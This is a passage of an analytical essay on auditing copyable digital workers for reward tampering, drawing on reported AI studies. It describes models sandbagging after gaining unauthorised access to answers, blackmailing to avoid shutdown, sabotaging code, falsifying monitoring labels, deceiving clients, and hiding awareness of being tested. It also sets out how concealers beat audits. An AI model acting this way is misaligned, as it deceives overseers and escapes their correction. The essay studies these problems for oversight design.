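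AI systems have also shown direct signs of concealment. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution. It reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." A concealer who had tampered with her score would do something very close to this. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Højmark and colleagues add that, in the extreme, a reward-seeker might try to seize the reward process itself, a concern they trace to 2024 work by Denison and colleagues.

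More recently, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* presented four case studies of misbehaviour by frontier models from several developers, including sabotaged code and falsified labels for monitoring AI. A model that falsifies such labels interferes with an audit, regardless of why it does so.

Deception in language models often involves no reward tampering. In the bidding experiment by Ying and colleagues, the agents misled clients but didn't alter any reward or score. The experiment shows that competition can reward dishonest selling, which an employer might profit from for a while, but it gives no evidence about whether such agents would edit their own rewards.

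Counting dishonest turns can make agents look more honest even when they make more false claims. Ying and colleagues asked some agents to look for honest ways to win when they rewrote their instructions. Gemini-2.5-Pro then won every contract, and the share of its turns that contained a false claim fell to about 40 percent, from 82 percent without this guidance. But Gemini and Kimi-K2 averaged 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session with the guidance, while agents without it averaged about 3.7. The guided agents had apparently packed more false claims into fewer turns.

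Agents that had looked for deceptive ways to win were also worse at recognising their own deception. Among these agents, Gemini identified 67 percent of its deception and Qwen3-Max-Preview 70 percent, while agents given other guidance, or none, identified all of theirs. Ying and colleagues call this self-deception. But the experiment compared the agents' answers with the truth and did not separately measure what they believed, so they might equally have been concealing what they had done.

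*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a model can learn to pass a test without improving elsewhere. Anthropic had found that Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the model refused to misbehave. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three staged situations involving blackmail, sabotaged research and framing someone for a crime.

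| Additional training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Refusals that also explain the ethical reasons | about 3% |
| A larger set of refusals with reasons | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the test nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test but didn't reduce it in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. Penalising visible misbehaviour has sometimes hidden it in other models too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

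All of this could have happened without the model hiding anything. Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem was mostly a gap in safety training, which consisted largely of ordinary conversations. In unfamiliar situations, the model fell back on what it had learned earlier, including from stories about badly behaved AIs. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the model is more like the mimic than the concealer, because training changed the behaviour that the test measured and left much of its other behaviour unchanged.

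Another kind of training generalised better. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. These conversations are quite unlike the test, in which the model itself faces the dilemma and has to act. Yet training on 3 million tokens (words and word fragments) of these conversations worked as well on the test as training on about 85 million tokens of dilemmas that resembled the test, and the model also did better on a separate, broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for it, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent.

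The experiments mostly used Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, and the assessments covered a limited range of situations. Even so, the results suggest that an employer who retrains lawyers after an audit should avoid cases that closely resemble the audit. A lawyer who has practised refusing to edit her reward in a hundred staged situations may have learned to refuse only in staged situations. She might learn more from advising a colleague who is deciding whether to edit his own reward, and the employer could still use the staged situations as a test.

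## What testing copies can show, and when appearance is enough

Staged situations make better tests when the worker has never met them before, and copying makes that easy to arrange. An employer can start a thousand copies of one lawyer from the same saved state and offer each the same temptation, varying the details. Each copy meets it for the first time because it remembers no earlier tests. If the employer deletes each copy afterwards, none can warn the others.

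Shulman thinks such tests, together with direct observation of the copies' software, could give a clear picture of a template's loyalties. Working copies start from the same state, so the result applies to them too, but only until experience changes them. He therefore proposes that workers accept deletion after a limited time and that fresh copies replace them. The firm then never employs anyone who has drifted far from the mind it tested, but it loses whatever each copy learned on the job.

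### Tests that only copying allows

The test copies must find the situation believable. Hanson's simulations, which ems agree to enter and cannot tell from reality, would work. Hanson expects each simulation to have several functions, so one session might train a lawyer, check her drafting and give her a chance to edit her reward. The main expense is the other people in the scene. He thinks intelligent characters will usually cost too much to include, presumably because a convincing client would also have to be an em. A scene with a client and two colleagues takes four ems to test one. Testing a lawyer on solitary tasks is cheaper, but it shows only how she behaves when alone. Realism is already a problem in tests of AI systems, and in January 2026 Anthropic made the scenarios in its auditing tool Petri more realistic because models can notice that they are being tested.

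An employer can also learn from a clan's reputation, which reflects far more behaviour than any one firm could test. Hanson expects clans to invest in the firms that employ them, in which case a clan would lose money if its members gamed the firm's evaluations. Concern for the clan's reputation may also deter workers who don't fear personal punishment. In their tentative *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) note that threatening an individual has little effect on minds that would sacrifice themselves for a group, and that sanctions may have to target the group's goals instead. But a clan that wants to protect its reputation also has a reason to hide any members who wirehead anyway. Hanson also expects favouritism to be a worse problem within clans than it is within families today, so a firm would be unwise to let a clan audit its own members.

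A thorough inspection would expose clients' secrets and the worker's private thoughts, so the clients and the worker both have reason to refuse it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access, report whether it had found criminal activity, and then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public so that everyone could check how it works. Hanson's "safe" is similar. Two spurs go into a sealed environment, and only one bit of information comes out. An employer could find out whether a lawyer had edited her reward without learning anything about her clients.

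The drawback of this privacy is that nobody finds out how she did it. Auditors can't use a yes or no to improve the next inspection, and an inspector that forgets every case never gains experience. The only way to check a verdict is to run another inspector, and a copy of the first will probably repeat its mistakes. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that cryptography may make some things easier to hide in digital form.

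Outsiders may not trust an inspector that the firm supplies. Shulman proposes joint teams for rival states, and the same arrangement could suit a firm and its customers. Each side contributes copies, any member can raise the alarm on its own, and all messages are short and public so that nobody can pass secrets in code. The team regularly goes back to a saved state, which also erases what it has seen. This arrangement needs hardware for several inspectors, when one might have been enough.

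Archives let auditors compare a digital lawyer with her own state a year ago, which allows for her temperament. If they compared her with the average lawyer, they might suspect her merely because she is cheerful. Ofria finally stopped his programs from beating his test by comparing them with their ancestors. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved states of a mind could observe the effects of later modifications and approve or veto them. An earlier state might object to a change that the present worker has come to like and would never report. It might also mistake expertise for corruption, or approve of wireheading because it already wanted to try it. Comparison with an archive also can't reveal tampering that happened before the archive began.

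All these inspections become less informative if the firm copies workers according to the results. A firm can protect one test by keeping it out of copying decisions, so that copying doesn't select for workers who pass it. The firm can then use the test to estimate how much tampering the ordinary audits miss. Suppose it tests 1,000 lawyers with clean records and finds 20 tamperers. If the test catches half of all tamperers, about 40 of the 1,000, or 4 percent, are tampering.

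The firm can estimate what share of tamperers the test catches by editing the rewards of some copies itself and counting how many of those copies the test finds. Anthropic did something comparable when it tried its pre-release audits on models it had trained to sabotage the company overtly. Such trials measure only how well an audit detects the kinds of misconduct the testers thought of, and overt sabotage is presumably among the easiest to detect.

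The hard part is leaving the 20 lawyers in their jobs. If the firm withdraws their template, the reserved test becomes one more audit that lineages have to pass. If the firm instead redesigns the ordinary audits in response, it still selects somewhat for passing the reserved test, but much more slowly.

### Twenty clean audits

How much a clean record is worth depends on the kind of tamperer the employer wants to rule out. Suppose that non-tamperers always pass, that auditors catch an open tamperer 30 percent of the time and a concealer 1 percent of the time, and that each audit is independent of the others. The chance of passing twenty audits in a row is then

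- 1 for a non-tamperer
- 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, for an open tamperer
- 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, for a concealer.

A non-tamperer is therefore about 1,250 times as likely as an open tamperer to have twenty clean audits, but only 1.2 times as likely as a concealer. If the workforce starts with 9 percent open tamperers and 1 percent concealers, about 0.9 percent of the workers with clean records are tamperers, and nearly all of those tamperers are concealers.

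False alarms can make a perfect audit record evidence for concealment rather than against it. If auditors wrongly fail non-tamperers in 2 percent of audits, 67 percent of non-tamperers pass all twenty, compared with 82 percent of concealers. A concealer is then 1.2 times as likely as a non-tamperer to have a perfect record.

If audits were independent, about 710 clean ones would be as strong evidence against concealment as twenty are against open tampering, and a firm with thousands of copies could run that many in a morning. But audits of copies from one template are unlikely to be independent, because if the template can recognise a staged temptation, all its copies can too.

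Suppose that a fraction *g* of concealers can beat this kind of audit every time, and that auditors catch each of the others with probability *q* per audit. Then

*P*(*n* clean audits | concealer) = *g* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *q*)<sup>n</sup>

With *g* at 80 percent and *q* at 5 percent, the first audit still catches 1 percent of concealers. The two assumptions give the same result after one audit but very different results after a thousand.

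| Clean audits | Evidence against concealment if audits are independent | Evidence if 80% of concealers always pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 times | 1.01 times |
| 20 | 1.2 times | 1.15 times |
| 100 | 2.7 times | 1.25 times |
| 1,000 | 23,000 times | 1.25 times |

In the last column, the evidence can never exceed 1/*g*, or 1.25, however many copies the firm tests. A different kind of test that catches half of the concealers who always pass the first kind would raise the limit to 2.5.

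Repetition does help detect habits that appear at random, and an employer can test copies thousands of times, which would be impossible with a human candidate. If a lawyer tampers in one session out of a thousand, whether or not anyone is watching, 3,000 test sessions have a 95 percent chance of including at least one case.

### Reading the software

Tests of behaviour tend to miss a concealer because she controls how she behaves. The blogger James Henry (2026) argues in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that a model which behaves differently when watched defeats testing, but does not obviously defeat someone reading what it computes. A concealer has to work out that she may be under inspection and decide to behave, and that reasoning happens somewhere in her software even if nothing she does reveals it. Auditors can also read a paused template, which cannot react to them.

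If a lawyer wireheads by changing one line of code, comparing her code with the original would expose her. Changes in what she wants would be harder to find. In his reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that the values of a large mind can easily be separated from its other parts, and says detecting differences in values might be quite expensive. He does think ems could read the surface of one another's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. The best reader would then be another copy of the lawyer, since their brains match most closely, but that copy might also be the most inclined to protect her.

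Reading the internal states of AI systems is no longer speculative. A language model's internal state is a long list of numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of models trained to translate those numbers. One model turns them into a written description, and the other tries to recover them from the description alone. The better the recovery, the more information the description must contain. When Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases in which the model believed it was being tested, the belief a concealer would rely on, but didn't say so.

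Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed these findings by independent methods. They needed to because the training rewards only accurate recovery, so a description could help the second model recover the numbers and still mislead a human reader. In another trial, automated auditors investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Auditors with the translations did better than those without, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

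Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full account of how neural networks work. As of December 2026, it gives more weight to research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that auditors may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already monitors models with tools that translate their internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

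Other groups are similarly cautious. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it too was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that researchers poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques, and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

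Reading is better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, quoted in Henry's *Whatever the Odds* (2026), expects interpretability to be able to demonstrate misalignment but says that failure to do so "tells us little." Suppose, for illustration, that a reader flags 60 percent of concealers and 1 percent of non-tamperers. A concealer is then 60 times as likely as a non-tamperer to be flagged, but a non-tamperer is only about 2.5 times as likely as a concealer to get a clean reading. A clean reading is still stronger evidence than twenty of the behavioural audits above.

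Even so, a firm shouldn't delete everyone the reader flags. In a workforce of 10,000 with 100 concealers and no other tamperers, the reader flags 60 concealers and 99 honest workers. A flag is a good reason to investigate. If the firm also chooses its templates by these readings, the remaining tamperers will increasingly be mimics that the reader can't detect.

### When honest conduct is all the employer needs

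Suppose a firm mixes tests into ordinary work so well that its workers can't tell the two apart. A concealer can then never safely do anything that would fail a test, so she has to work honestly throughout.

Fairly rare tests can still deter tampering. If one hour in a hundred is a test, and a test catches half of the workers who tamper during it, each hour of tampering carries a 0.5 percent chance of discovery. Suppose the firm deletes workers it catches, and a worker values an hour of tampering as much as one extra hour of ordinary life. She will abstain if she expects to live for more than another 200 hours. A spur with eight hours left will tamper, unless it cares about its lineage.

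Mimics don't weigh risks like this, but mixing the tests into ordinary work affects them too, because a habit of tampering only outside audits no longer protects a lineage when any hour might be an audit. If the firm tests often enough, and tests working copies as well as new templates, it selects workers by how they behave on the job.

An employer of contract lawyers might reasonably be satisfied with good conduct in tests. Some of the lawyers may be honest only because they expect to be caught, but the clauses they write are just as good, and few human employers ask for more. A lawyer whose wireheading never affected her conduct would also pass, without harming the firm.

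Why a worker behaves honestly matters more in jobs that give her power over inspections, such as a lawyer who joins the committee that designs the audits or a power grid operator who can disconnect the monitors. A worker who behaved well only because she was inspected may change once she controls the inspections, and the firm couldn't predict this from her record. The firm could simulate the promotion first, but she would probably suspect a test and behave well, and she might behave just as well at the start of the real job.

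A worker's suspicion that she is being tested protects the firm only until she sees something that a simulation couldn't plausibly include. If intelligent characters are as expensive to simulate as Hanson thinks, a worker who spends months dealing with hundreds of capable colleagues can be fairly sure that they are real. Tests are therefore least convincing for the most powerful jobs. It would be safer to avoid creating jobs that nobody inspects, perhaps by using joint teams like Shulman's. Hanson expects em rulers to put spurs in high-trust roles. Each spur would have little time to abuse the position, but also little future to lose by doing so.

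### When every copy fails together

Honest conduct in tests is also weak evidence of whether copies will fail independently. Suppose each lawyer has a one in a thousand chance of failing badly on any given day. If a million lawyers fail independently, about 1,000 of them fail each day, and the firm can plan for that. If they all fail for the same reason, the average number of failures is the same, but the firm sees none on most days and then loses its whole workforce at once. Over a year of 250 working days, the chance of at least one total failure is 22 percent. Until one happens, the firm's record looks better than that of a competitor whose lawyers fail independently.

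Copies of one template could fail together without communicating with each other. If they are all concealers who would stop behaving well on hearing that audits had ended, a rumour to that effect could make them all stop in the same afternoon. Testing a million copies beforehand would not reveal this unless one of the tests included such a rumour.

An attacker can exploit the same similarity that makes testing so easy for the lawyer's employer. Bostrom and Shulman point out that experiments on exact copies can reveal a mind's psychological vulnerabilities and help perfect attacks, which would then work on an entire clan. Someone who stole one copy of the lawyer could try bribes and arguments on it in private, restarting it after every failure, until something worked.

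Using several templates limits the damage a flawed one can do. If scores are normally distributed, the ten highest scorers among 10,000 candidates average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.85 for the best one. So a firm that divides its work among ten templates gives up nearly half a standard deviation in average score. It may recover some of this, since Hanson argues that copying everyone from a single em would greatly reduce innovation. But ten templates that passed the same audits may share any flaws those audits missed, so a firm that wants its templates to fail independently should also vary how it tests them.

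### How the worker feels

Workers who behave identically may have very different lives. One lawyer may enjoy her work, while another drafts equally good contracts because she is afraid of deletion. A third may wirehead a little and be happier than either. Selection by conduct doesn't distinguish them, and an audit that removed only the third would make the workforce less happy without improving its contracts.

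This matters if digital workers have experiences. Bostrom and Shulman think accurate brain emulations would be conscious, and that whoever creates a digital mind has a duty to consider its welfare if it meets the threshold for moral status. They don't think a mind's consent is always enough to protect it, because a firm could engineer a worker's consent, or find one unusually compliant person and copy her into an enormous exploited class. Bostrom and Shulman would try to avoid creating minds likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of being created.

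The tests raise the same concern. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running a program twice produces twice as much experience, other things being equal. On this view, a frightening scenario run on 1,000 copies would produce 1,000 frightening experiences, which a firm should weigh along with the audit's hardware costs and lost work. A firm could reduce this harm by testing with mild temptations instead of threats.

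The firm could also archive workers who fail an audit instead of erasing them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving the states of early AI systems so that people can compensate them later for restrictions imposed for safety. Archiving would also let the firm correct false alarms, and would make deletion less frightening. A worker who expects to be revived on good terms has less reason to hide her tampering, but also less reason to avoid tampering.

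### Removing the option to tamper

An employer could try to make tampering impossible instead of looking for workers who would tamper. In a tamper-resistant reward system, the worker's software would receive the reward signal but have no way to change how the system produces it. The employer then wouldn't need to know what the worker wants. As long as the system resisted tampering, it would stop a concealer, a mimic and a spur in its last minute equally well.

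A lock is also easier to test than a motive. The firm can ask engineers to attack the lock, or promise a long retirement to any copy that breaks it, and success would be fairly obvious. The firm doesn't have to guess whether a copy only pretended to try if the copy wants the retirement more than it wants to keep the weakness for later.

Such a lock might be practical for an AI system with a separate reward program, but a brain emulation may have no separate part to lock. If Hanson is right that values are hard to separate from the rest of a mind, an emulation's reward system may be too. A complete lock might also block the ordinary learning that makes an emulated lawyer better at her job, since people come to enjoy new things as they gain skill. And locking the reward function doesn't protect its inputs. A lawyer who couldn't edit her satisfaction might still feed herself false evidence that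 her contracts had been approved.

Someone also has to control access to the worker's reward system. Bostrom and Shulman note that electronic interventions could directly reprogram a digital mind's goals and reward system. An intruder who gained the access an employer keeps for repairs would have the same power. One safeguard would be to require approval from an earlier saved state of the worker before anyone, including the employer, could change her reward.

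Selection doesn't require anyone to foresee how workers might tamper, because any method that lowers the score leaves a lineage with fewer copies. But selection can only act on tampering that occurs, so it can't remove would-be wireheaders while a perfect lock prevents them from tampering.

Because the workers can be copied, the firm can keep the lock on its working copies' rewards and remove it from some test copies, in otherwise ordinary conditions, to see which templates leave their rewards alone. It has to isolate the unlocked copies and delete or archive them afterwards, because one that returned to work could teach its colleagues how to edit their rewards. As with any other test, copies that can tell they are being tested may leave their rewards alone only for the duration of the test.

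If the lock and the testing fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their separate chances. Suppose the lock has a 1 percent chance of failing in a year, and half of the workers would tamper if it did. Each worker then has a 0.5 percent chance of tampering that year. If testing reduces the share of willing tamperers to 2 percent, the chance falls to 0.02 percent. In practice, willing tamperers are the workers most likely to attack the lock, so removing them should also make it less likely to fail. But if all the workers come from one template, either nearly all of them are willing or nearly none are, and the firm could still lose them all at once.

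A firm with many templates and work it can check daily could reasonably rely on selection, since most failures would be small and it could replace the workers responsible. A good lock matters much more for a million copies of one grid operator, because the first visible failure might be a disaster. If no good lock exists, the firm could give the operator less control or use more templates.

A lock would also prevent a worker from relieving her own distress. A lawyer who could edit her reward might do so to get through a miserable year. An employer who takes away that ability has more reason to find out whether her work is making her miserable.
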